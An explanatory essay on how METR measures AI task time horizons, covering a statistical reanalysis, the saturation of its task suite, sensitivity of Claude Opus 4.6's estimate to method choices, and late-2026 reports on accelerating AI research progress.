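Looking for a bend on a logarithmic scale means assuming that each doubling of the horizon is an equal step. Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by reanalysing the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve whose shape they estimated from the data.

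The curve was nearly straight for most lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, longer tasks were barely harder for AI systems than shorter ones. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A flat stretch can produce a bend without any change in the pace of progress. Suppose, using invented figures, that ability rises steadily, but the step from 3 to 30 minutes takes four months and the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a year. Each step is a tenfold increase, or 3.3 doublings, so the doubling time would be 1.2 months during the first step and 3.6 months during the second. An observer would report a sharp slowdown, even though the systems had improved at the same pace throughout.

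The flat stretch, where the 2023 and 2024 windows start, covers the GPT-4-era models. Nguyen and Fithian's method changes the horizons of some of these models by more than METR's stated uncertainty, so doubling times that depend on those horizons are less reliable than they look.

This does not mean the 2024 speed-up is an illusion. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's straight-line method uses performance on tasks of every length, so one flat stretch barely affects it. A bend in METR's chart therefore mostly reflects a change in how fast ability is growing, even where the figure in minutes is doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian say explicitly that they do not dispute the exponential growth.

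The finding is a bigger problem for interpreting future bends in METR's chart. Tasks that take people weeks could be surprisingly easy or hard for AI systems compared with tasks that take a day. If the chart bent upwards or downwards at 100 hours, an observer would first have to check whether progress had changed or only the relationship between how long tasks take people and how hard they are for AI.

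### The edge of the task suite

By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were no longer hard enough to show where the best systems' success rate fell below 50%. None was longer than 30 hours, and the systems failed too few of them. If a system succeeded at every task, its best-fitting time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, would be infinite. If it fails only a few, the estimate depends largely on the formula used to fit the curve.

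Alexander Barry showed how much this matters in a March note for METR (2026). He recalculated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 under different choices:

| Choice | Horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's published method | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |
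| Leave out public tasks and correct the lengths | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, Opus 4.6 gets credit for better results than it achieved, yet its horizon falls by a quarter. The model occasionally fails very easy tasks, and METR's formula can fit those failures only by making the success rate decline more slowly as tasks get longer. Without enough long tasks to pull the curve down, a slower decline means it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper and moves the crossing to a shorter task length.

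The fall in the fourth row comes almost entirely from a handful of optimisation tasks at which Opus 4.6 did especially well. shash42 (2025) had made a related complaint in *How to game the METR plot*, that a new model almost automatically continues the trend if it solves just one more task.

The lowest figure in the table is 1.2 doublings below the highest, or more than three months of progress at the fastest of METR's three rates. Barry considers most of the alternatives reasonable and notes that they generally stay within METR's wide margins of error. Such errors are tolerable when estimating a trend over seven years but far too large for deciding whether growth changed in the last six months.

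In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### The updates of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, reports results from a longer set of tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. He gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

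This is slower than a doubling every 89 days, but METR's new tasks make the two rates hard to compare. The LessWrong post expected a slowdown once reinforcement learning had used up its room to grow. Neither that slowdown nor a plateau had clearly arrived. The Wharton group's two-part model was supposed to diverge from the seven-month exponential in July, when that exponential was at roughly five hours, about an eighth of a working week.

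The update also included tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Epoch AI's warning about checkable answers, but they show only that models are less able at this kind of work, not how fast they are improving at it.

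Two weeks earlier, METR had reported on progress inside Anthropic after more than two months of access to its data. It estimated that by October 2026, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to Anthropic using AI in its research. It cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't properly check the conclusion.

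The interpretation of that speed-up depends partly on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that one could argue from public models alone that ability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out. The difference affects forecasts because a single jump brings every later milestone forward by the same amount, while a faster rate brings more distant milestones forward by more. A few data points after a jump can't reliably distinguish the two, and only Anthropic and METR have seen the deciding points in full.

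In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that METR's series measures the wrong thing. He looks at how OpenAI's staff use AI in their research, where tasks are messier than METR's. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks that AI completed successfully 80% of the time grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would imply. Four months is only about one doubling at METR's latest rate, so a modest error at either end could hide much of the growth. But his objection can hold even if METR judged its own tasks correctly. Ability on short, checkable work could still be doubling every few months while ability on the work researchers delegate to AI grows at a different rate. An observer would then have to find the phase of each series separately.
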